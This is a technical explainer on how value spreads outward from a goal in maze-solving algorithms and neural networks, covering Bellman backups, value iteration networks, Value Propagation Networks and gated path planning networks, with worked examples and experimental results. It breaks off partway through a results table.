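# How value spreads outward from a goal in maze-solving and value-iteration networks, and whether this is planning

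## What does it mean for value to spread outward from a goal?

A maze is a set of cells and the moves between them. One way to solve it is to start at the goal and work outward. The solver writes a number on each cell next to the goal, uses those numbers to work out the numbers for the cells one step further away, and continues until every cell has a number that measures how good it is to be there. A traveller can then reach the goal from any cell by always moving to the neighbour with the best number. Programs have numbered mazes cell by cell since the 1950s. Some neural networks do something similar, in some cases because engineers built the procedure into them and in others, perhaps, because training produced it.

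The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions that collect reward. A *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. In a simple maze, the state is the cell the traveller occupies. An *action* is a move. A *reward* is a number the traveller receives on making a move, and it is zero for most moves in a maze. The *discount factor*, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward on the first move counts in full, the second is multiplied by γ, the third by γ², and so on. The *value* of a cell is the largest total discounted reward the traveller can collect starting from that cell.

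A cell's value depends on the best course of action from that cell, and finding it by comparing every possible route would take a lot of computation. With four moves available at each cell, there are about 1.1 trillion sequences of twenty moves. The mathematician Richard Bellman avoided this by observing that the best course from a cell consists of one move followed by the best course from wherever that move leads. The solver therefore only has to compare single moves, not whole routes. A *Bellman backup* makes this comparison for one cell, setting its value from its reward and the values of the cells reachable in one move.

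Vₙ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ · Vₙ(s′) ]

Here, s is the cell, a is a move available there, R(s, a) is the reward for that move, s′ is the cell where the move ends, and n is the number of update rounds so far. *Value iteration* repeats the backup on all cells until the values stop changing. *Value Propagation Networks* (Nardelli, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2018) describes this as propagating rewards until they reach a fixed point, where another backup would leave the values unchanged.

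This saves a lot of work. LaValle (2020), in *Backward value iteration*, derives the same recurrence for costs, with a minimum instead of a maximum, and finds that the work grows with the number of cells times the number of moves times the number of rounds. On a 16-by-16 grid with four moves per cell, twenty rounds require 20,480 move evaluations.

### A ring of eight cells

In a small example, eight cells form a ring. From the start S, the traveller can reach the goal G in three steps one way (S, a1, a2, G) or five steps the other way (S, b1, b2, b3, b4, G). Moves go in both directions between neighbours. Entering G gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other move gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9. All values start at zero, and each backup updates every cell at once from the values in the row above.

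| After backup | G | a2 | a1 | S | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The columns follow the ring round, so b4 at the right-hand edge is also next to G. G itself stays at zero because the reward comes on the move into it and nothing remains to collect afterwards. (Nardelli and colleagues handle such a cell as an absorbing state, whose only move is a loop back to itself that pays nothing.)

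At the first backup only a2 and b4 change, since only they have a move that earns a reward. At the second, a1 gets 0.9 times the value of its neighbour a2, which is now 1. S gets its first value, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, at the third. In general, a cell d steps from G first gets a value at backup d, and that value is 0.9 to the power d−1. This is because the cell has a neighbour at distance d−1, which got its value one backup earlier, and the backup multiplies that value by 0.9.

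The *front* is the set of cells that the signal reaches at a given iteration. On the ring, the front is first a2 and b4, then a1 and b3, then S and b2, and finally b1, where the two arms meet.

The long route enters the calculation for S only at backup 5, once b1 has a nonzero value. Moving to b1 is then worth 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.6561, the correct value for a reward of 1 on the fifth move. Moving to a1, on the short route, is still worth 0.81. Because S takes the larger of the two, its value doesn't change.

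After n backups, the number on a cell is the most reward that a traveller starting there could collect in n moves. The zeros in the upper rows are therefore correct for a traveller with that few moves left. For example, S is still zero after backup 2 because a traveller cannot get from S to G in two moves.

Discounting is needed to make value fall with distance from G. With γ set to 1, value would still spread from G at one cell per backup, but every cell except G would settle at 1. A traveller at S would then have no reason to prefer a1 to b1, and could follow the values and still move back and forth between two cells forever.

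Once every cell has a value, the traveller can choose each step from the values alone. *Computing navigation functions*, a textbook section on robot planning, points out that the best actions can be recovered from just the cost-to-go, the cost-based counterpart of value. At S, the traveller compares the neighbouring values, 0.81 and 0.6561, and steps to a1, which has the higher one. A traveller moved to b3 can carry on from there without recalculating the values.

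### Breadth-first search, run from the goal

With equal step costs, the front in the table is the front of breadth-first search, which visits all cells one step from its starting point, then all cells two steps away, and so on. Here the search starts at G. LaValle (2020), in *Wavefront propagation algorithms*, describes the method for a grid. Wave 0 holds the goal, its neighbours form wave 1 with cost 1, their unvisited neighbours form wave 2 with cost 2, and the process stops when no reachable cell is left. Each cell's wave number is its distance d from the goal, and a cell at distance d in the ring has value 0.9 to the power d−1.

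*Maze Structure and Information Retrieval*, by Estrin, recounts an algorithm that E. F. Moore presented in 1957. The algorithm tags the origin with 0, its neighbours with 1, and so on until it tags the destination. It then traces a path back from the destination by always moving to a smaller tag. Estrin noticed that the tagging barely depends on the destination, which only determines when it stops. Similarly, when value spreads from a goal, the same tags work for every possible start, and following them traces the path from the start to the goal.

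Breadth-first search does less work than value iteration because it visits each cell once, whereas value iteration recomputes every cell in every round. On the ring, value iteration makes 28 cell updates over four backups (leaving out G), and only seven of them change a value. The extra work lets value iteration handle more general problems.

Suppose that a1 is muddy and entering it carries a penalty of 0.3. At backup 3 the front reaches S as before and gives it 0.81 − 0.3 = 0.51. At backup 5 the route through b1 gives S a value of 0.6561, as before, but this is now the higher value, so the best move from S changes from a1 to b1. When penalties are unequal, then, the first value to reach a cell may be wrong, and a solver that stops as soon as the front has passed will sometimes choose the wrong route. Dijkstra's algorithm, the classic shortest-path method, avoids this by keeping a sorted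 queue of cells and settling the one with the lowest total penalty first. LaValle (2020), in *Dijkstra Revisited*, treats it as value iteration restricted to the cells whose values can still change, and says that the main reason to keep full value iteration, which is slower, is that it extends to many more problems, including those with uncertain moves.

When moves are uncertain, the backup replaces the value of the next cell with the average value of all the cells where the move might end, weighted by probability. *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) starts from this general form. If every move on the ring succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the traveller in place, a2 gets 0.8 at the first backup, 0.944 at the second and about 0.970 at the third, approaching 0.976 but never reaching it. The front still advances one cell per backup, but the values behind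 it keep changing. For this reason, the program in *RL value iteration*, a textbook section on the algorithm, stops once the largest change in a round falls below a small threshold.

The same section works through the example of a gambler who bets on coin flips and wants to reach $100. The value of each sum is the probability of reaching $100 from it. If the coin comes up heads 40 per cent of the time, a gambler with $75 can stake $25 and win on one flip, so the first backup gives $75 a value of 0.4. A second backup adds the chance of losing that flip and then winning from the remaining $50, which raises the value to 0.64. Value spreads from the goal here even though the problem has no corridors, with distance measured in flips.

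What the front looks like depends on the order of updates and the choice of reward. The front moves one cell per backup when all cells update together. The program in *RL value iteration* overwrites each value in place, so if it visits a2, a1 and S in that order, all three have their final values after a single round. The reward matters because many maze problems give −1 per step, with no discount and no reward at the goal. If all values start at zero, every cell except G then drops by 1 at each backup until the front reaches it. The signal from the goal still travels one cell at a time, but it appears as values that stop changing, so anyone looking for cells that change from zero would miss it.

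*Goal-anchored propagation* is the wider term for any computation whose signal starts at the goal and reaches nearer cells before farther ones. The signal may be a value, a step count, or just a mark that the cell has been reached.

### Two things called backward

Value iteration moves information backward, against the direction of travel. As the traveller goes from S to a1 to a2 to G, value spreads from a2 to a1 to S. If a one-way door let the traveller step from a1 to S but not from S to a1, a1 would keep its 0.9, but none of it would reach S, even though the two cells are adjacent. S would get its value only at backup 5, when 0.6561 would reach it through b1.

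Backpropagation is a different process, though its similar name causes confusion. A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which uses adjustable *weights* to turn a list of numbers (its *activations*) into another list. Backpropagation happens only during training. It starts from the error in the network's answer and works back through the layers to find how much each weight contributed, so that the training program can adjust the weights. Value spreads anew each time the network receives a maze, changing the activations while the weights stay fixed. In a network whose layers each perform one backup, value moves forward through the layers as it moves backward through the maze.

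A *convolution* computes a new number for every cell of a map as a weighted sum over the cell and its close neighbours. It uses the same small grid of weights everywhere, called the *kernel*, which is often three cells by three. A *recurrent network* applies the same layer repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next input, and the *iteration count K* is the number of times it applies the layer. Repeating a convolution resembles value iteration, and value iteration networks use this resemblance by making each repeat act as a backup. A *transformer layer*, the building block of today's language models, updates each item in a sequence by mixing in information from other items, with weights computed from the items themselves. It can connect cells at opposite ends of a maze in one step, so a signal inside a transformer need not advance cell by cell.

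A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read some quantity, such as a cell's distance from the goal, out of a network's activations. An *intervention* changes an activation to test whether behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. On the ring, a probe might recover the value 0.81 at S even if the network never uses it. An intervention would overwrite the 0.9 at a1 with zero just before the network picks its move. If the network chooses by comparing values, the traveller at S should now move toward b1.

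It is unclear whether spreading value from a goal is planning. Tamar and colleagues call it a planning computation, and on the ring the backups do evaluate the consequences of moves before the traveller makes any. But the same few operations run whichever cell is the goal, and someone else has to specify that cell, so the process might instead be a fixed routing procedure that takes the goal as an input.

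## How does a value iteration network turn the backup into a convolution?

Value iteration needs the reward for each move and the cell where each move ends. A program that receives only a picture of a map has neither. The value iteration network, which Tamar and colleagues introduced in 2016, learns its own internal rewards and moves, which make up a *latent decision problem*. The network runs K rounds of something like a backup on this problem and uses the results to choose the traveller's next step. The internal rewards and moves don't have to match the real ones. For instance, the latent reward can be strongly negative on obstacles even if the real task only counts steps, because the best route through the latent problem is still a good route through the real map.

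An ordinary convolutional network can learn a *policy*, a rule that gives a move for every situation, by going straight from picture to move. Tamar and colleagues found that such *reactive* networks were easy to train on a fixed set of maps but did poorly on new ones. They hoped that a network containing the planning algorithm would handle new maps better.

### From map image to move

In the grid experiments, the input is an image with two layers of numbers, or *channels*. One has a 1 at every obstacle and the other has a 1 at the goal, with zeros elsewhere. The traveller's position is a separate input.

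A small convolutional network first turns this image into a *reward image*, which has one number R(x) for each cell x. The repeated part of the network then takes the reward image and the current value map, which starts at zero, and computes a number for every latent action a at every cell. In the notation of Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018), in *Gated Path Planning Networks*, which gives reward and value separate kernels, the calculation is roughly this:

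Qₖ(a, x) = Σ_δ [ Wᴿ(a, δ) · R(x + δ) + Wⱽ(a, δ) · Vₖ₋₁(x + δ) ]

Vₖ(x) = maxₐ Qₖ(a, x)

Here, k counts the iterations and δ runs over the nine positions in a 3-by-3 kernel. The first line is a convolution with one output channel per action. Q is the *action value*, the value of taking action a at x and acting well from then on. The second line takes the maximum across the channels at each cell to give the new value map. The network stacks that map on the reward image and feeds both back into the convolution. It runs K iterations in all, using the same kernels each time.

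Finally, the network discards all action values except those at the traveller's own cell, since choosing a move only requires comparing the cells one move away. A last layer multiplies the remaining values by a weight matrix and converts the result into probabilities for the possible moves.

In the Bellman backup's terms, Wᴿ collects the reward, and Wⱽ takes the place of the discount factor times the probability of ending up in each neighbouring cell. The designers fix the number of iterations K, the kernel size, the number of channels and the maximum over channels. Training sets the weights of the reward network, both groups of kernels and the final matrix. Backpropagation can adjust all of these weights together, so the network can learn from correct moves alone, without target values for the cells. Wⱽ need not hold proper probabilities, however, so it is a separate question whether a trained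 network carries out value iteration in the strict sense.

### Kernels written by hand

Tamar and colleagues give an example of a correct kernel for a north-west move, in which Wⱽ has γ in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. For an east move, the γ goes in the middle of the right-hand column. Suppose Wᴿ has a 1 in the same place, so that the channel also adds the reward of the cell the traveller enters. Take γ = 0.9 and a corridor with the goal at its east end, where R is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The front then advances as it did on the ring of eight cells, and the three cells nearest the goal get first values of 1, 0.9 and 0.81.

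The values then stop matching those on the ring, where entering the goal ended the episode. Here the goal has the same kernels as any other cell, so the traveller can leave it again. At the second iteration, the goal gets a value of 0.9 from its neighbour. At the third, the neighbour's value rises to 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81, as if the traveller could step off the goal and collect the reward twice. A traveller who compares neighbouring cells will still walk toward the goal, but the numbers are no longer the true values of the maze.

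Walls cause a similar difficulty. A move east fails in the real maze if there is a wall to the east, but it succeeds everywhere in the latent problem, so the network can only make walls unattractive by giving them a bad reward. Tamar and colleagues note this limitation and say that their networks still found successful routes by shaping the reward.

### The grid experiment

For each map size, the training set had 5,000 random maps with seven shortest paths on each, from random starts to random goals. Each step of a path was a training example, labelled with the correct direction out of eight. Learning from demonstrations like this is called *imitation learning*. The reward network had 150 kernels in its first layer and one in its second, and the repeated part had ten action channels. There were only eight possible moves, so the channels need not match them one for one.

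The network is small. Excluding bias terms, the sizes given imply about 4,050 weights in the reward network, 180 in the repeated part and 80 in the final matrix.

The iteration count K was 10, 20 or 36, depending on map size. With diagonal moves, the opposite corners of an empty 28-by-28 map are 27 steps apart, so 36 iterations leave some room for detours. Tamar and colleagues also tried a two-level version that first runs backups on a half-size copy of the map. This version succeeded 98.1 per cent of the time on the 28-by-28 maps with K set to only 16.

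*Value Iteration Networks* compares the value iteration network with two reactive ones. The first was a plain convolutional network with five convolutional layers. The second was a *fully convolutional* network whose first-layer kernels spanned the whole map, which let information about the goal reach every cell in one step. On a 16-by-16 map, this first layer alone has about 288,000 weights. The networks were tested on maps that were not in the training set, and a run counted as a success if the network's moves led to the goal without hitting an obstacle.

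| Map size | K | Value iteration network | Plain convolutional | Fully convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 10 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16×16 | 20 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28×28 | 36 | 97% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

The gap is small on the smallest maps and more than 20 percentage points on the largest, but it hardly shows up in the accuracy of single moves. On the 28-by-28 maps, the value iteration network disagreed with the demonstrated move 11 per cent of the time and the fully convolutional network only 9 per cent. Tamar and colleagues explain this by arguing that the reactive networks learn the easily predictable parts of a path and fail at the parts that matter, whereas the value iteration network makes its errors where they do less harm. Some of its errors may not be errors, because open ground often has several equally short routes and a demonstration shows only one.

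Tamar and colleagues also plotted the learned maps for a sample grid. The reward was very negative at obstacles, very positive at the goal and slightly negative everywhere else. The value map peaked at the goal and sloped down around the obstacles, so moving toward higher values would lead around them to the goal. They took this as clear evidence that the network had learned a useful planning computation.

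A single sample is weak evidence about what happens across thousands of maps, but the network's design adds some support. The final layer receives only the ten action values at the traveller's cell, so any information about a distant goal has to reach it through the value map. In most other networks, a researcher who found a value map like this would still have to show that the network uses it.

Tamar and colleagues also tested whether sharing weights between iterations helps. The network reuses one set of kernels because the Bellman backup is the same in every round. They trained a version with separate kernels for each of the K iterations, which can in principle do everything the original can. On the 16-by-16 maps, this version succeeded 95.6 per cent of the time, against 99.3 for the original. With a fifth of the training data, the figures were 91.9 and 98.2 per cent. So sharing helps,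 and it helps more when data are scarce. But the version without sharing still did much better than the plain convolutional network, which succeeded 87.6 per cent of the time. Much of the value iteration network's advantage on these maps must therefore come from something other than repeating an identical step, perhaps the depth of the network or the maximum over actions.

### Earlier maze networks

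Placing the same small recurrent network at every cell of a maze goes back to the 1990s. In *Neural Network Design for J Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming*, Pang and Werbos gave such a network the obstacles and the goal, ran it for 20 iterations, and trained it to output the cost-to-go of every clear square. The training had to trace the error back through all 20 iterations. It failed when they used a method that needed less computation and adjusted the weights as if only the last iteration mattered.

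The forerunner that Tamar and colleagues cite is 2007 work by Roman Ilin, Robert Kozma and Paul Werbos. Their longer account of that line of work, *Beyond Feedforward Models Trained by Backpropagation* (2007), describes a network in which each cell exchanges outputs with its four neighbours for 20 internal steps and then gives its path length to the goal. They trained it on 30 five-by-five mazes and tested it on ten new ones. Between 75 and 80 per cent of the directions implied by its output were correct, compared with the 50 per cent they expected by chance.

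Those results are modest because it was hard to find good weights through training. Wunsch and Marks showed in *The Cellular Simultaneous Recurrent Network Adaptive Critic Design* that the maze problem has a simple closed-form solution in this kind of network, so the weights can be set without any training.

These older networks differ from the 2016 network in two main ways. They learned from correct path lengths that a conventional program had computed beforehand, so their designers specified the value map directly. Tamar and colleagues supplied only correct moves, and the value map appeared as a by-product. They also built the maximum over actions into every iteration, whereas the older networks had to approximate any such comparison with general-purpose units.

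### Learning from reward, and from other inputs

Demonstrations require a solver that can already find the best path. Tamar and colleagues therefore also trained the network by trial and error, using reinforcement learning. The traveller received a reward of +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into a hole and −0.01 for any other step. An untrained traveller almost never finds a distant goal by wandering, so training began with goals one step away and moved them further off as the average return improved.

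On new 8-by-8 maps, the value iteration network reached the goal 90.9 per cent of the time and a convolutional network 86.9 per cent. On 16-by-16 maps, the value iteration network reached it 82.5 per cent of the time and the convolutional network 33.1 per cent, even though the latter had twice as many training iterations. The value iteration network's success rate on the 16-by-16 maps was about 17 percentage points lower than when it learned from demonstrations.

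The reward image can also come from a photograph instead of an obstacle map. In one experiment, the input was an overhead photograph of Mars, and slopes of 10 degrees or more counted as obstacles. The network received no elevation data or obstacle labels. It learned only from correct moves and succeeded 84.8 per cent of the time. A conventional planner reached 90.3 per cent using an obstacle detector trained on the true labels.

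The latent problem can also be much coarser than the real one. Tamar and colleagues trained a network to steer a particle with mass and inertia among obstacles, using a value map on a 16-by-16 grid as a rough guide. On new layouts the particle ended up an average of 0.35 from its target, against 0.59 with a convolutional network. In a search task on a simplified Wikipedia, the latent problem covered less than 3 per cent of the pages. The network barely beat a reactive baseline when searches began at the root page (1,030 successes against 1,025, out of 2,000). The difference was larger when they began at random pages (346 against 304, out of 4,000), though both figures are low. Tamar and colleagues suggest that in a tree of categories each page already contains clues to the way down, so planning helps mainly when the search must first go back up.

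All these numbers date from 2016, and later work found the network less dependable. Lee and colleagues retrained value iteration networks on 15-by-15 mazes and found that performance fluctuated between passes through the training data and with the random starting weights. For a traveller moving in the four compass directions, the best combination of settings gave a success rate of 94.1 per cent. With 3-by-3 kernels, the network found a shortest path from 55.6 per cent of starting cells when the iteration count K was 5, 93.4 per cent when it was 20 and only 71.2 per cent when it was 30. The drop at K = 30 is odd, because further rounds of true value iteration would do no harm.

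Lee and colleagues also replaced the maximum with a standard gated update, a recurrent step that learns how much of its old contents to keep. This gated network has less of value iteration built in, yet it found shortest paths from 99.2 per cent of cells at its best settings, against 93.9 per cent for the value iteration network. Its lead grew with fewer training mazes, though one would expect it to shrink if the built-in backup were what helps a network generalise. Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether the backup structure gives no benefit or whether the difficulty of training hides the benefit.

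### Letting each cell control how much value passes through

Nardelli and colleagues did the opposite and built in more of the problem's structure. Their Value Propagation Networks address a flaw in how the 2016 network represents walls. If a wall is only a cell with a bad reward, walking through it scores better than taking a long enough detour. Suppose each ordinary step has a reward of -0.01, entering a wall has a reward of -1, and there is no discounting. A route through one wall then scores better than a legal route if it saves at least 100 steps. Small training maps have no detours that long, so the mistake appears only on larger maps.

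Their remedy is to have the network set how much of its neighbours' value each cell receives. A convolutional network takes the map as input and gives every cell x a reward and a pass-through factor p(x) between 0 and 1. This network contains all the learned weights, and the repeated update has none. In the first version, VProp, the reward combines a reward for entering a cell with a penalty for leaving one.

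v(x) ← max( v(x), max over neighbours y of [ p(x) · v(y) + r_in(y) − r_out(x) ] )

If a cell's entry reward equals its exit cost, it can act as an absorbing goal, which the plain convolution could not represent. But VProp can still learn to mark a wall in two ways, with a low pass-through or with a high exit cost, and the second brings back the problem with detours. Nardelli and colleagues therefore proposed another version, MVProp, that leaves only the first way open. It gives each cell a single reward r(x), which is also the cell's starting value, and uses this update:

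v(x) ← max( v(x), max over neighbours y of [ r(x) + p(x) · (v(y) − r(x)) ] )

*Learning Functionally Decomposed Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning* (Christen, Jendele and colleagues, 2020) describes MVProp using a reward map with 0 at the goal and −1 everywhere else. This worked example uses the same map and assumes a pass-through of 0.9 for every open cell and 0 for every wall.

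| Cell | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | keeps its starting value | 0 |
| One step away | −1 + 0.9 × (0 + 1) | −0.1 |
| Two steps away | −1 + 0.9 × (−0.1 + 1) | −0.19 |
| Three steps away | −1 + 0.9 × (−0.19 + 1) | −0.271 |
| Wall next to the goal | −1 + 0 × (0 + 1) | −1 |

The wall stays at −1 however high its neighbours' values are. An open cell that borders only walls also stays at −1, because −1 + 0.9 × (−1 + 1) is −1. Value can reach the far side of a wall only through a path of open cells around it.

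Adding 1 to each number gives 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 along the corridor and 0 at the wall. Nardelli and colleagues' networks keep rewards and pass-through factors between 0 and 1, so with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, they would produce these shifted numbers. The value of a cell is then the product of the pass-through factors along the best route from it to the goal, including the cell's own factor but not the goal's. A muddy cell with a factor of 0.5 would reduce the value about as much as six or seven ordinary steps.

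The update also avoids the runaway values of the hand-written kernels. It equals p(x) · v(y) + (1 − p(x)) · r(x), a weighted average of a neighbour's value and the cell's own reward, so no cell's value can exceed the largest reward on the map. In the example, the goal's value stays at 0 because leaving the goal and returning gives no higher value.

As on the ring, the traveller moves to the neighbour with the highest value. This rule assumes that every move leads reliably to one adjacent cell. The 2016 network had to learn where each move leads, but VProp and MVProp have this built in, so they only have to learn which cells block the way and where the reward is.

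Nardelli and colleagues trained all three designs by reinforcement learning and averaged five runs of each. On the 16-by-16 maps from the 2016 experiments, the value iteration network won 63.6 per cent of the time, VProp 94.4 per cent and MVProp 100 per cent. MVProp also won every time on 64-by-64 maps, where the value iteration network almost always failed. Nardelli and colleagues used their own version of the value iteration network as the baseline. Tamar and colleagues had reported 82.5 per cent for the original on 16-by-16 maps, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

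### Maps that change during the journey

The same paper tested the networks in worlds where other things move. In some, enemies stepped at random or stood still, alone or mixed with fixed walls. In another, called *avalanche*, objects fell across the map. In the hardest, one to six pursuers chased the traveller. The map changes after every step, so the network has to recompute all its values each time. To save computation, Nardelli and colleagues trained only on 8-by-8 maps, then tested on maps of up to 32 by 32. MVProp handled the larger maps and clearly outperformed the value iteration network.

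MVProp's update has no term for where an enemy will be next, so each round of propagation treats the map as fixed. If the traveller keeps its distance from a pursuer, that must be because the convolutional network has learned to lower the pass-through or reward of cells near enemies, and because MVProp recalculates the values after every move. This is weaker foresight than simulating the enemy's moves, but it was evidently enough for many of these tasks.

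Another test used the video game StarCraft, where enemy units attack anything that comes too close and movement is less exact than on a grid. On small maps, MVProp learned to get around the enemies to the goal in most random setups. It did about as well when working from screen pixels, though training took longer. The value iteration network did poorly in both cases.

Other researchers have since used MVProp in larger systems. Christen and colleagues used it to pick nearby target positions for simulated bodies, from a rolling ball to a humanoid, while a separate network controlled the movements. *Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning via Induced Model Sparsity* (Spilsbury and Ilin, 2022) used it in a system that follows written goals such as "go to a red box". (This is Alexander Ilin, not the Roman Ilin of the 2007 maze network.) One module matches the words to an object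 on an 8-by-8 grid and marks its cell, and MVProp spreads value from there. With 50 demonstrations per goal, the system did about as well as standard networks did with 2,500. When an ordinary convolutional network replaced MVProp, the system still learned from few examples but performed somewhat worse, so the module that finds the goal seems to account for most of the reduction in demonstrations.

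## Do trained value iteration networks really carry out value iteration?

Tamar and colleagues claimed only that the repeated part of their network can perform approximate value iteration. Whether a trained network does so depends on the weights that training finds. Those weights might not implement a Bellman backup, or they might implement a correct backup for the wrong problem, such as one where the traveller can walk through walls.

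### What the kernels are free to do

In value iteration, the weights on the neighbours' values are never negative, and for each move they sum to γ. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, point out that the 2016 network enforces neither condition and applies the same kernel at every cell of every map. The 2016 paper allows the kernel to depend on the map in principle, but its implementation uses a fixed one.

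The sum of the weights matters a lot. In the corridor with the goal at its east end, if the kernel for an east move held 1.1 instead of the hand-written 0.9, the three cells nearest the goal would first get values of 1, 1.1 and 1.21. Value would then rise with distance from the goal, and a traveller who followed it would walk away from the goal.

If the absolute values of the weights in each channel instead sum to at most 0.9, each iteration shrinks the largest difference between any two value maps to at most nine tenths of its size. The values therefore settle on the same final map wherever they start, as they do in value iteration. Negative weights can meet this condition and still make no sense as a backup, because a move would look better as the cell it leads to got worse.

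This would be easy to check in a trained network, because with ten channels and 3-by-3 kernels, only 90 weights apply to the value map. But published work seldom reports them.

Wang and colleagues avoided the problem in their own design by forcing each kernel to hold positive numbers that sum to one, as value iteration requires. This constraint also kept training stable in a 600-layer network. When they removed it, the error signals in backpropagation grew until the weights overflowed, so the network failed on every task.

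### Walls that cost instead of block

Even if its weights are proper probabilities, a kernel that is the same at every cell cannot block a move into a wall, so the network has to represent walls with a negative reward. The size of the penalty needed depends on the maze.

Suppose the traveller is at S, the dead end of a corridor. A single wall cell separates S from a cell next to the goal, so the goal is three steps away through the wall. The legal route back out of the corridor takes eight steps, some of them diagonal. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. Going through the wall is worth 0.9² = 0.81 minus the wall penalty, and the legal route is worth 0.9⁷ = 0.478. The traveller therefore tries to walk into the wall unless the penalty exceeds about 0.33.

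The penalty must be larger when the legal route is longer. If that route took 20 steps, it would be worth 0.135 and the penalty would have to exceed 0.675. The hand-written kernels also allow the goal reward to be collected repeatedly, so after many iterations all the values grow to about 5.3 times their proper size. This raises the penalty needed at S from 0.33 to about 1.75.

A large enough penalty exists in each of these cases, but training on demonstrations raises the penalty only about as far as the training maps require.

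Too small a penalty can also leave the traveller stuck. With a penalty of 0.2, S gets a value of 0.61. The next cell back along the corridor then gets 0.9 × 0.61 = 0.549 by way of S, more than the 0.531 it should get from the legal route. So a traveller in that cell steps into the dead end at S, tries to go through the wall, and stays there.

### What inspection has found

Ishida and Henriques looked for this fault in *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021). They trained a value iteration network on 4,000 mazes and compared the scores it gave to the moves at each cell. At 24.6 per cent of cells, at least one move that ended in a collision scored as high as or higher than a legal move. For their own stricter design, the figure was 1.6 per cent. The traveller also often got stuck at false peaks in the value map, much as in the corridor.

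A cell fails the test if any colliding move outscores the worst legal move, even if the best move is legal, so the 24.6 per cent is not a collision rate. The result shows that the network's latent problem often differs from the real maze in a way that matters, but not that the network fails to do value iteration. Exact value iteration on the corridor with a wall penalty of 0.2 would fail the same test at S.

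Direct inspection of this kind seems to be rare. Lee and colleagues show one learned reward map, which has the same pattern as the 2016 plots. In *Capability Iteration Network for Robot Path Planning*, Nie, Gao and colleagues (2021) compare the value map of a trained value iteration network with the exact values for the same maze. They describe the learned reward map as messy. Judging by eye, they found that their own network's value map was sharper at the edges of obstacles and generally matched the exact one. None of these checks measures how closely a trained network's values match the exact ones across many mazes.

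A side experiment by Lee and colleagues gives some indirect evidence. They compared trained networks with exact value iteration on 15-by-15 mazes, using 20 iterations. In one version of the task, the traveller faces a direction and can drive forward or turn by 90 degrees. The value iteration network found shortest paths from 97.8 per cent of starting positions, while exact value iteration found them from only 85.1 per cent, presumably because it also stopped after 20 iterations, before value had reached the farthest positions. When the traveller moved in the four compass directions, exact value iteration did better, with 94.2 per cent against the network's 85.8 per cent.

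In the driving task, the trained network seems to have found good moves where 20 true backups would have given it no information for choosing them. One possible explanation is that exact value iteration needs a round for every turn, whereas the network works on a map of cells and may carry value around a corner without using an iteration for the turn. It would then do better because it was solving a simpler problem than the real one. Lee and colleagues examined the network's weights and rewards to see why it did so well on this task, but found no explanation.

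### Gated Path Planning Networks

Lee and colleagues also asked whether the network needs to resemble value iteration at all. They noticed that each iteration is close to an ordinary recurrent update, which adds the weighted input to the weighted previous state and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. The network's update differs mainly in using a maximum over channels as the nonlinear function and in carrying forward only one number per cell.

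The gated update in their Gated Path Planning Network is a *long short-term memory*, or LSTM, a standard recurrent unit from 1997. Each map cell now holds a *hidden state*, which is a list of numbers, and a separate memory. At each iteration, a convolution gathers the hidden states around the cell and reduces them to a single number. The LSTM uses this number and the cell's old hidden state to compute *gates*, which are factors between 0 and 1. The gates set how much of the old memory the cell keeps, how much new content it adds, and how much of the result appears in its next hidden state.

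This removes value iteration's maximum over moves and the single number that serves as a cell's value. The version Lee and colleagues tested also receives the reward map only at the start, whereas value iteration adds the reward in every round.

They trained both kinds of network on 25,000 mazes and tested them on 5,000 new ones. To make each maze, they generated a layout in which all cells were connected and then deleted walls at random. They gave the value iteration network 600 channels and the gated network a hidden state of 150 numbers, because an LSTM's four sets of weights would make the gated network about four times as large at the same width.

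The table gives the percentage of starting cells from which each network found a shortest path when the traveller could move in four directions. Each result uses the best iteration count K for that kernel size.

| Kernel size | Value iteration network | Gated network |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 93.4% | 97.6% |
| 5×5 | 93.9% | 98.6% |
| 7×7 | 92.7% | 99.0% |
| 9×9 | 86.8% | 99.0% |
| 11×11 | 87.6% | 99.2% |

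A larger kernel lets information travel further in one iteration. An 11-by-11 kernel reaches five cells in each direction, and with it the gated network found shortest paths from 93.0 per cent of cells after five iterations. The value iteration network's best result was only slightly higher and took 20 iterations. The value iteration network did worse with kernels larger than 5 by 5. In the driving task with an 11-by-11 kernel, its score fell from 87.9 per cent with five iterations to 22.3 per cent with 20, and with 30 its training diverged.

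With 3-by-3 kernels, the gated network improved from 66.2 per cent at K = 5 to 97.4 at K = 20 and 97.6 at K = 30. Its performance did not drop at 30 iterations, as the value iteration network's did.

The gated network was also more consistent. Lee and colleagues trained each network three times, from different random starting weights, on 100,000 mazes. For four-direction moves, the standard deviation on the validation mazes was between 0.6 and 1.5 percentage points for the value iteration network, depending on K, and at most 0.1 for the gated one. On the smaller training set, the gated network exceeded 95 per cent after five passes through the data, while the value iteration network did not reach 95 per cent in 30 passes.

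The next table breaks down the gated network's lead, in percentage points, by the number of training mazes and the kind of movement.

| Training mazes | Four directions | Eight directions | Driving and turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
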